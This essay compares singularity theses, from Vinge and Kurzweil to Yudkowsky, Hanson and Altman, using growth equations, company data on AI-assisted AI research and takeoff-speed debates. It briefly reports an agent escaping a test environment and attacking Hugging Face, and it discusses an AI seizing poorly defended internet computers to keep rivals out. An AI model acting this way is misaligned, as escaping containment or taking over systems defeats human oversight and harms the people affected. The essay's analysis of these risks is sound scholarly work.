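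His distinction between speed and intelligence helps more in judging whether the visions are compatible. He imagines machines that take two years of their own time to design successors twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After twenty generations, the machines are about a million times as fast but not quite seven times as intelligent. Kurzweil's price curves measure something close to speed, but Vinge's horizon depends on intelligence, so Kurzweil could be right about every price and still not know whether there is a horizon.

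Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, tries to unite the visions in a formula: singularity = acceleration + discontinuity + superintelligence. He finds all three features in every careful account that predicts a singularity by mid-century. The formula omits causes, so two accounts can fit it and still disagree about what drives the change. Eden also lets the discontinuity last anywhere from a few hours to several decades, so the formula fits both sides of the 2002 quarrel and doesn't settle it.

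Eden discusses the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts only part of the formula. Chaisson expects acceleration and superintelligence but no discontinuity. He sees no reason to think this step is more important, on a cosmic scale, than the earlier appearance of other complex systems. Kurzweil's view is close to this. He said in the chat that people who merge with the technology will be able to keep up and won't notice a break.

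Eden draws a second distinction, between machines that surpass people and people who use technology to raise their own intelligence. He associates the first with grave danger and the second with the end of disease, ageing and hunger, and he blames much of the confusion in the press on mixing them up. This distinction separates Yudkowsky from Kurzweil better than the formula does, though Vinge's four routes include both kinds.

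### Authors who mix the visions

An objection to all these classifications is that the main texts already mix the visions. Sandberg observes that Vinge's 1993 essay uses several meanings of "singularity" and that its account of accelerating progress restates Good's argument. Vinge also based his predicted dates on hardware trends, so the essay contains all three visions, including the one it made famous.

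Kurzweil mixed the visions within an hour. When the host of the chat asked what the singularity would look like from the inside, Kurzweil replied, "By definition, we cannot describe processes whose intelligence exceeds our own." This is very close to the strong event horizon thesis. He then predicted that superintelligent machines would serve unenhanced humans with a trivial part of their capacity and honour them as ancestors. This contradicts his first answer, because he couldn't promise that such minds would be grateful if he couldn't describe them.

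The host asked why the machines should bother. Kurzweil said they would want to preserve knowledge of their past, as people do. Vinge quoted a better reason he had heard from Yudkowsky: "They were designed originally to like us." This reason at least depends on their original design, which people might control before the machines surpass them.

Kurzweil also concluded that machines would far surpass human intelligence, but without relying on Yudkowsky's mechanism, recursive self-improvement. He gave three other reasons: computing power keeps growing, machines handle information more accurately, and they can share what they learn. When Yudkowsky asked about the first team to build a self-improving AI, Kurzweil doubted that there would be a clear threshold, because narrow forms of self-improvement already existed and would gradually broaden.

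These mixtures don't refute Yudkowsky's thesis, which is about claims rather than the people who make them. But readers can't reliably tell from an author's name what that author claims about a given period.

### Altman's gentle singularity

A more recent mixture comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In June 2025 he published a short essay in which each of the three visions has its own vocabulary. This is how the main statements of Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, divide:

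| Vision | Statements in the essay |
|---|---|
| Event horizon | Humanity is "past the event horizon". It is hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035. |
| Accelerating change | Progress follows "one smooth curve". AI will probably find novel insights in 2026, and robots may do real-world tasks in 2027. People merge with machines slowly. |
| Intelligence explosion | "The takeoff has started." AI that helps people to build better AI is a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Robots may soon build other robots. |

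In Vinge's sense, humanity can't pass the event horizon until superhuman minds exist, and Altman says only that superintelligence is close. He also describes life beyond the horizon with some confidence, writing that in the 2030s people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes.

Other writers use the phrase differently. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, takes it to mean the point where AI begins to improve itself. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, takes it to mean a point of no return. Hutter used the image in much the same way in 2012, comparing society to a spaceship that could in principle escape a nearby black hole but lacks the engines. Reading the phrase as a point of no return removes the contradiction, because a traveller might cross such a line without noticing, and Altman remarks that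 the world is much less weird so far than it should be. But he would then be claiming that nobody can stop the process, and he doesn't argue for that.

Altman's smooth curve is harder to reconcile with recursive self-improvement. He says that if AI lets researchers do ten years of work in a year or a month, the rate of progress will obviously be quite different. That would make research 10 or 120 times as fast. A curve can steepen this much and stay smooth, but Altman says his "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". That describes steady exponential growth, which looks the same from every point on the curve. If the growth rate itself rose tenfold, people would see that the curve had changed. The two passages agree only if AI's help is just enough to offset the growing difficulty of research, which is roughly the answer that Yudkowsky found bizarre in 2002.

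Altman also expects that living through the change will feel "impressive but manageable". In the 2002 chat, Vinge repeated a remark by Moravec that someone who rides the curve of improving intellect sees no singularity. But Vinge applied this only to people whose own minds improve, and said that the transition could be "pretty unknowable" for everyone else. Altman also reassures the many people who he thinks will choose to live much as they do now.

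Altman's essay is coherent if each claim is read in its modest version: technology accelerates, AI helps to keep it accelerating, and nobody can foresee the details. But "event horizon" and "takeoff" suggest much more. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complains instead that Altman tries to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. Altman can't answer him by pointing to the shape of the curve, since smooth progress could still end badly.

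A year later Altman dropped the gradual language. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said in a podcast interview published in July 2026, soon after an agent running on OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes the analyst Brian Jackson, who disagreed because the AI hadn't set its own goals or shown that it could sustain itself. Neither criterion is part of any of the three theses. Unpredictability is Vinge's thesis, but Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes it to Kurzweil. The article also calls Altman's gradual change a different theory, although his smooth curve and slow merger are close to Kurzweil's thesis.

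Such mix-ups matter when someone argues against "the singularity". Klainerman presents recursive self-improvement as the mechanism behind Vinge's prediction and doubts that AI can sustain it. Current systems improve towards objectives that people give them, and he asks what objective could have led a machine to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. He expects major improvements in AI to depend on new ideas from humans for the foreseeable future. If he is right, there will be no intelligence explosion in that period. The event horizon thesis could still be true, because it only requires a mind that surpasses ours, whether or not that mind can build its own successor.

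## What growth curve does each vision need, and what does the evidence show?

A short equation turns Kurzweil and Yudkowsky's disagreement about the strength of the feedback loop into a number:

dI/dt = a · I^p

Here I is capability, and dI/dt is its yearly gain. The constant a sets the overall pace, and the exponent p measures how strongly capability speeds its own growth. At p = 0, the yearly gain is constant. At p = 1, a system twice as capable gains twice as much per year, which is exponential growth. Above 1, doubling the capability more than doubles the yearly gain.

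Suppose I starts at 1 and a is 0.35 a year, so that growth begins at 35% a year whatever p is.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.47 |
| 4 years | 2.9 | 4.1 | 11 |
| 5 years | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 5.7 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| Formula | (1 + at/2)² | e^(at) | 1/(1 − at/2)² |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. At p = 0.5, that is 1.41 times as long, so capability keeps growing but doubles less and less often. At p = 1.5, it is 0.71 times as long, and infinitely many doublings fit into 5.7 years. Yudkowsky's 1996 sum, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, is the case p = 2.

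The curves are hard to tell apart at the start. After one year the fastest is about 6% above the slowest, but after five years it is eighteen times as high. Someone who measured capability with a 10% error during the first year would learn almost nothing about p.

### The curve behind each vision

Kurzweil needs p to stay near 1 or a little above it. If x is the computing power that $1,000 buys, his formula for the twentieth century amounts to dx/dt = 0.012 · x · ln(10¹¹x). The logarithm makes p slightly greater than 1, about 1.07 in 1900 and 1.02 in 2000, and p falls towards 1 as x grows. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, shows that equations of this kind fall in a narrow range where growth is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. If p were well below 1, Kurzweil's doubling times would lengthen and the events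 he predicts would come later. He also needs intelligence to keep pace with the falling price of computing, which the formula doesn't cover.

Yudkowsky's vision requires capability to rise sharply but not to become infinite, and either a large a or a large p can produce such a rise. Suppose AI systems take over AI research and a jumps a hundredfold, from 0.35 to 35. With p = 1, capability then grows a thousandfold in about ten weeks. Even with p = 0.5, this takes only 21 months. Evidence that p is below 1 would therefore not by itself rule out a sudden explosion, though it would mean that the percentage growth rate falls as the explosion continues.

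Vinge's vision doesn't require a particular growth curve, because growth in every column of the table eventually passes any given level. Only a ceiling below the superhuman level would keep growth from reaching it. The curve does matter for his further expectation that the transition would be very short.

### Where p comes from

Economists already had a model of research that yields a value for p. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* starts from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

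dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and when it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is greater than 0 because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, p is 1 − β, which is always below 1, so growth is slower than exponential.

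Recent models of AI let A stand for how efficiently software uses computing power. If AI systems do the research, the number of researchers is the amount of computing, C, multiplied by A. Putting L = C · A into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With C held fixed, p is now 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β. If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, a constant number of human researchers gives p = 0.4, while AI researchers give p = 1.2. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases, but the AI workforce grows with each discovery.

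This model increases the number of researchers but not their intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this a labour explosion and treats it as a rough lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their intelligence. Chalmers similarly distinguishes speed from intelligence. A million tireless researchers of ordinary ability would satisfy the equation, but they would not meet Vinge's requirement of greater-than-human intelligence.

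### The time around the loop

The equation assumes that every gain feeds back instantly, but training a new model or building a new chip takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the duration of one trip around the loop the generation time. It replaces the smooth equation with separate steps:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Aₙ is capability after n rounds and f(Aₙ) is the gain from the next one. If improvements in the earlier p = 1.5 case take hold only once a year, capability is 7.8 after five years and 15 after six, by which time the smooth curve has already reached infinity. After ten years, capability is about 4,900. This growth is faster than exponential, but capability stays finite after any finite number of rounds.

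If Tₙ is the length of the nth round, growth reaches infinity at a definite date only under two conditions:

- The rounds shorten so fast that T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- The gains from all the rounds together exceed every limit.

Rounds of ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on add up to one year, so they meet the condition on time. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit even though each round is shorter than the last. Larger gains per round cannot make up for this. If the nth round lasted 1/n of a year, a system that multiplied its capability by 2^A in every round would still never reach infinite capability, whereas a system that added only 1/n in the nth round would reach it if that round lasted 1/n^1.01 of a year.

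Generation times are very unlikely to shrink to zero. A successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades to design, and a better way to train models takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but it would soon run out of such improvements if the model stayed the same. If generation times shrink only to some minimum, and each generation's gains are proportional to capability, growth settles into a fast exponential.

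*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore predicts that capability will first grow exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Growth then continues exponentially at machine speed until it levels off near some limit. This curve is close to what Yudkowsky's thesis requires, and it never reaches infinity. Even without a change in the curve's shape, a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

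The same analysis shows that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or exclude growth that reaches infinity, because the outcome depends on the entire future relation between capability and progress. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%, and the pattern continued, capability would grow as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. Capability would stay finite at every date, even though the early data would look like a curve heading for infinity.

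### Software, chip technology and chip production

How long a round takes depends on what the AI is improving. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), also from Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems develop better training methods and other software for the next AI systems. In the chip technology loop, they design better chips. In the chip production loop, they and their robots build more chip factories.

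The authors expect AI to automate the loops in that order, because software work is entirely virtual while chip production requires robots across a vast supply chain. They also expect each loop to keep running when the next one starts. Their estimates use effective compute, which counts better software as additional computing power.

| What AI has automated | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress speeds up | Room for growth in effective compute |
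|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | about 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Software and chip technology | Many months, to print new chips | about 75% | 10¹⁸-fold |
| All three | Years, to build new factories | about 90% | 10²³-fold |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and the odds leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. In recent years, each thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced roughly one jump in ability the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that relation holds, an increase of twelve orders of magnitude would produce roughly four such jumps.

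Their condition for acceleration is that doubling the input to a loop must more than double its output, which is equivalent to p exceeding 1. In Jones's equation, each doubling of a steadily growing research effort brings r = λ/β doublings of technology, so r exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. For software, they cite Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r = 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If twice as many researchers get twice as much done (λ = 1), then p = 2 − 1/r. The central estimate gives p = 1.17, but the range runs from −0.5 to 1.7, which includes growth that fades almost at once and growth faster than in the example above.

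For chips, Davidson and colleagues put r at about 5 when all research inputs, including equipment, double together. They expect r to be lower if only the thinking increases, and also as chips approach physical limits. The argument for the production loop is the simplest, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Any improvement in the robots puts the loop above the threshold, unless raw materials become scarce faster than technology can compensate.

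They consider several paths plausible. A software explosion might advance quickly through three orders of magnitude, then stall until chips catch up. Or the software loop might never accelerate on its own, in which case the explosion would begin at roughly the pace of 2020–2024 and take off only as industry grows. They think a takeoff within minutes, hours or days now looks very unlikely, because training a leading model takes about three months and computing power is limited. This is evidence against the shortest takeoff times that Yudkowsky and Vinge allowed for.

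### The case for diminishing returns

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, expected AI to surpass people within thirty or forty years but doubted that runaway improvement would follow. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) points out that AI projects often make easy gains early and then struggle. If each gain is smaller than the last, which can also defeat Good's argument, a system might improve itself forever without ever doubling its ability.

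That limit holds if each gain is half the last. But if the gains are ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the system more than doubles its ability in three rounds and eventually passes any given level. How fast the gains from AI research shrink is an empirical question.

Another argument, which Walsh considers among the strongest, is that getting better at a task isn't the same as getting better at learning. Deep learning had transformed speech recognition by 2016, but this didn't improve deep learning itself, which people still had to refine by hand. People also find it easier to learn new skills than to learn how to learn. Walsh's argument was a fair description of the AI of 2016, which had no part in designing its successors. Current systems write code and run experiments for AI research, so the gap Walsh saw has narrowed, although their contribution to better learning methods remains uncertain.

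He also denies that human-level intelligence is a natural tipping point, since he sees it as one region on a scale that runs from cockroaches upwards. He grants that there may be a tipping point elsewhere. In the models above, the tipping point is the ability to do AI research well, which a system might have while still being worse than people at many other things.

Walsh adds that whether growth counts as exponential depends on the scale, as with chess ratings. This makes it awkward to define the singularity as exponential growth in intelligence, as Walsh does. The scale matters less for a finite-time singularity, because a quantity and its logarithm reach infinity at the same moment. But some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of the average time between a machine's mistakes, which becomes infinite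 once the machine stops making them.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) takes the hypothesis to mean that self-improving systems quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2% growth a year, or twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. Most advocates propose even faster growth. Thorstad argues that such growth is so unusual that advocates need strong evidence for it, and that showing it to be physically possible isn't enough.

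He uses world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, as a warning against extending a fast curve. A well-known model from 1960 fitted a curve with p above 1, which implied that population would become infinite by 2026. The curve matched past data well, but people began to have fewer children, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

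Thorstad expects a similar slowdown in AI mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the careless fish get caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry made up for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity with ever more people and money.

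The last example also supports the other side. If research productivity fell eighteenfold and the pace held, research effort must have grown about eighteenfold, which is 4.2 doublings. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled more than 21 times in the same period. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of output, in line with the figure Davidson and colleagues use. Progress depended on outside funding because chips didn't do the research. If they did, and research effort grew in step with their output, the same diminishing returns would leave p well above 1.

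That requires AI to replace all the research inputs, including laboratories and test equipment, and the old ratio to hold near the physical limits of chips. Thorstad can reasonably ask for evidence of both. But falling research productivity doesn't by itself show that p is below 1, because p also depends on how much the research effort grows.

Thorstad also disputes the growth rate in Bostrom's version. *Summary*, an outline of the paper on a discussion forum, explains that Bostrom assumes a system's resistance to improvement falls in inverse proportion to its power. If the effort put into improving the system also rises in proportion to its power, p is 2. Thorstad replies that fifty years of enormous hardware gains produced much smaller gains in intelligence, so resistance has been rising. The size of those intelligence gains again depends on the units used.

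Some defenders of the singularity hypothesis now make a weaker claim. *Rebooting the singularity*, which answers recent philosophical critics, takes the hypothesis to be that a period of rapid technological progress will begin once AI systems can contribute to AI research. A tenfold speed-up for several years would satisfy this definition but might fall far short of the hypothesis that Thorstad attacks.

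### What the companies report

AI systems now do part of the work of building AI, which has given researchers something to measure since 2025. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began publishing how much of this work AI does. It uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4, the "leads" level, for 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. At that level it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and was not fully autonomous in any of it.

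Mint puts the starting point at under 1% in February, while a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, puts it at 1% in March. The rise is steep either way, but the figures come from Anthropic's own reading of its internal messages and documents.

The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure speed either. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code.

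*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects other figures that companies have released, including some from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of OpenAI's spending on coding agents (AI systems that write and edit code on their own).

| Measure | Change | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added per engineer per day | about 8 times as many in mid-2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic, about itself |
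| Productivity gain from using Claude | about fourfold | Anthropic staff, in a survey |
| Research decisions where Claude beat human researchers | 50% for the models of 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic, about its own model |
| Share of research computing spent on coding agents | 100 times as large after six months | OpenAI, about itself |
| Daily spending on coding agents by the median researcher | near zero in February 2026, about $600 in late August | OpenAI, about itself |

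Most of these figures measure how much researchers use AI. Researchers can produce more code without making more progress, and a company may spend heavily on agents before it knows what they are worth. The fourfold gain comes closest to the quantity in the growth equation, but it is the opinion of employees of the company that sells the product. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. An influential study found that the tools of early 2025 made programmers less productive.

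METR has also directly tested how well AI models do AI research, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours and cost roughly $2,500, though it considers this estimate very uncertain. Six AI models then tried to improve on a late, highly refined version, each with a budget of up to $10,000. That amount would pay for a speed-up of about 4% if people did the work. The article reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

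The contest is a narrow test, and the models started after people had already found the easy improvements, though starting late may be usual in AI research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones. Each new robot may clear its part of the tree quickly and then stop, so a burst of progress after a new model appears is weak evidence of how long the progress will last.

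### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, use the available numbers to estimate whether AI progress could already speed itself up with no further growth in staff or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. For the efficiency of AI algorithms, it means that p is greater than 1. Their condition multiplies the links of the loop:

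return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort. They take both to have tripled each year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A 2.7-fold increase in training compute has come with a rise of about 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must multiply research effort by at least 2.7, which they put at about 15% more research per point.

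They then estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers. If productivity has risen fourfold since then, each point added about 9%. At that rate, 6.5 points multiply research effort by only about 1.8. To reach the threshold, engineers' productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger.

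The conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list Ho's estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. The next table gives the strength of the loop, which must exceed 1, for both rates and two possible productivity gains.

| Productivity gain over the 16 points | Efficiency grows threefold a year | Efficiency grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
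| Fourfold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination passes the threshold, and it relies on the survey figure that Cunningham and colleagues distrust. It also assumes that research effort tripled each year. If coding agents made effort grow faster than that, the return to research would be lower.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably rising, but no company has published the data that would show it. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

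Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose a training run has two parts that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part infinitely efficient would only halve the computing the run needs. Better algorithms may also be useless without more computing power. In an extreme model in the paper's appendix, capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With compute fixed at 10 units, capability can't exceed 100, however good the algorithms get. In both cases, a spurt of growth ends once the input that isn't improving becomes the bottleneck.

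AI could also drive a feedback loop of self-improvement with skills that have little use elsewhere. It improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster, and those skills might be enough to keep algorithms improving. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow kind of acceleration more likely in the near term than one across all abilities. It would be the feedback loop Yudkowsky described, but it might not produce the broadly superior mind that he and Vinge expected.

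## Would one AI system race ahead, or would the whole economy speed up?

The variable I in the growth equation could stand for the capability of one program that rewrites its own code, the capability of a company, or the output of the whole world. Yudkowsky expects sudden change from a single AI improving itself. Hanson expects growth almost as startling, but more gradual and spread across an economy of many competing firms and machines. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety, notes that both men expect very fast change eventually.

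If one AI outgrows everyone else, its goals determine what happens next. But if thousands of systems grow together, each still has to deal with the others, and a bad goal in one of them does less damage unless they all share it.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) modelled humanity's output since two million BC. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so he used the economic historian Brad DeLong's estimates, which were based on population. This is reasonable for periods when nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, because new techniques then increased the population instead of making people richer.

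Hanson described the record as three periods of ordinary exponential growth, each far faster than the last. Ten years later, he gave rounder figures in an IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*.

| Growth mode | Doubling time in the paper's preferred model | Doubling time in the 2008 article |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | about 900 years |
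| Industry | 6.3 years | about 15 years |

The two figures for industry differ because, in the preferred model, the present is the middle of a slow transition. In that model, output was doubling about every 15 years around 2000, and the doubling time was falling toward 6.3 years.

Hanson suggests that a new growth mode begins as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy and becomes visible only when it is large enough to dominate. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double. He also suggests that a new mode may be unable to start until the economy reaches a certain size or density, which would explain why it didn't start earlier.

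If the next jump resembles the last two, the world economy will grow 60 to 250 times as fast. In the 2008 article, Hanson concludes that it would then double every week to every month. His arithmetic needs correcting, because dividing a doubling time of 15 years by 250 and 60 gives about three weeks to three months. His range fits the 6.3-year doubling time in his preferred model, which gives about nine to 38 days.

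Hanson explains such a jump by cheap artificial labour. He points out that wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so no improvement to a single industry could speed up the whole economy. His favoured route was to scan a human brain in detail and run a working copy on a computer. The first such machine might cost many billions of dollars to build, but the millionth copy perhaps only thousands. Firms could then add workers much faster than parents can raise children, and the cost of each worker would fall with the price of computing. Hanson differs most clearly from Good and Yudkowsky in that his argument doesn't require any machine to be more intelligent than a person.

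### A sample of two

Hanson's 54 data points for world output contain only two jumps between economic growth modes. He adds a third jump by counting the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years before humans appeared, as an earlier growth mode. He admits that brain size is a different quantity from economic output.

With so few cases, the forecast depends heavily on the model. In Hanson's preferred model, the next doubling time is 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which past jump one copies. Hanson calls this a "remarkably precise estimate". But the paper's other model, which adds four exponential curves, gives a range from about 18 days to four years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list the same year, Hanson (1998) gave a range of one month to four years.

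Hanson tested both models once, by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and predicting how much output would grow by 2000. Output grew 37-fold. The sum of four curves predicted 35-fold growth, while the preferred model, which gives the precise figure in weeks, predicted only 22-fold. The preferred model also implies that growth should now be rising towards 12% a year, but the world economy grew by only 3–4% a year in the decade after 2010, a rate that doubles output every 18 to 23 years.

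Separate modes also may not exist. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, points out that the faster growth of the last two centuries could come from a new mode or from continuous acceleration. Hanson compared his models with a simple curve that accelerates continuously, and the curve's average error was 10%, against less than 2% for his models. But the closer fit is not surprising, because his models have eight adjustable numbers and a simple accelerating curve has two or three. The foraging period is particularly uncertain because its doubling time comes mostly from two population estimates, about ten thousand people two million years ago and about four million at the start of farming, and an assumption that growth between them was steady.

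Hanson's series gives some reason to take a large jump seriously, because large jumps have happened before, but very little reason to expect any particular doubling time. The past jumps are also some evidence about who benefits, since farming and industry both spread across many societies and no single farm or factory gained control of the world.

### Few large insights or many small ones?

Yudkowsky thought that intelligence was different from other inventions, and he and Hanson argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. Scott Alexander, who followed the debate as a reader, writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson saw each technology as a starting point for the next, with gears leading to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

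Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are unusually good at improving one another. The company uses the improved tools to make still better ones instead of selling them, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson and Yudkowsky's book begins with Hanson asking a would-be investor what it would take to believe that such a plan had even a tiny chance.

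The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood computers, the most powerful invention of the century, long before almost anyone else, and he had a skilled team working on this plan. But the tools never made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

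Hanson doubted that Engelbart had merely missed a few key ideas. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which build up in a large community of makers and users. If improving minds also takes many small insights, a small team can't get far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky replied that the right comparison was with the arrival of animal brains and human brains. He thought Engelbart failed where brains had succeeded because of a difference in what he called recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Engelbart produced better tools for people but didn't change the people themselves.

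That is a fair answer about Engelbart, but it leaves open how many insights an AI would need. Recent AI research partly supports both men. In METR's training contest, the average improvement made training only about 4% faster, which looks like the many small insights Hanson describes. But Yudkowsky can cite the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all large language models now use.

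### Do improvements leak to rivals?

Even a few large insights would not give anyone a lasting lead if everyone soon learned them. Hanson therefore listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when winning once makes it easier to win again, and when a competitor can easily seize a resource and then defend it. The gap narrows when competitors can see one another's work, follow common standards, buy from one another or own shares in one another.

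Hanson thought history was moving towards smaller gaps between leaders and everyone else. All living things descend from one form of life, which left no trace of any rival, whereas farming and industry had many winners. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because people share more standards.

Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added that, while many people can use a good design once they know it, an AI that takes over poorly defended computers on the internet can keep other AIs out of them. Leaked knowledge doesn't give latecomers the machines that someone else already controls.

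The same lead in time also produces a larger gap in capability when growth is faster. Suppose two laboratories are on the same exponential path, six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every week, six months contain 26 doublings, and the leader is 67 million times as capable. To stay within a factor of two, the rival would have to copy each advance within a week. The dispute about leaks is therefore about whether the delay in copying would shrink as fast as the doubling time.

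### What the chimpanzee comparison shows

The human brain was Yudkowsky's main example of a small change with enormous effects. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" that humans have, but nowhere near 10% of the human impact on the world. Evolution can't have added many genes in the time available, so a modest change to a primate brain must have been enough to turn a creature that handles a few ancestral problems into one that can also build nuclear reactors.

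In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because evolution never selected them for it. Evolution selects for leaving offspring, and traits it isn't selecting for can change abruptly. AI developers want useful systems from the start and will spend money to make them more useful, so he argued that usefulness should rise more steadily than it did among primates.

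Yudkowsky answered that the reason for the jump doesn't matter. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it found a small change that opened up a huge range of abilities, so such changes exist and AI developers could find one too. He is right that this is possible, but it doesn't follow that developers will find such a change suddenly, after years of deliberately searching for it.

Hanson's table raises a further difficulty for Yudkowsky. People with large brains foraged for hundreds of thousands of years, and their numbers grew extremely slowly. Growth then became about 250 times faster with farming and about 60 times faster again with industry, although farmers and factory workers had much the same brains as foragers. The brain made these accelerations possible, but most of the human lead over chimpanzees came later, from knowledge that people shared and added to. An AI might be able to build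 up such knowledge by itself and much faster, but the comparison with chimpanzees supports Yudkowsky only if we assume that it can.

### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

In the same essay, Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff that is testable against economic statistics. World output must double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. AI Impacts quotes a companion condition, that an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling.

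| Doubling time of world output | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 3.5% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

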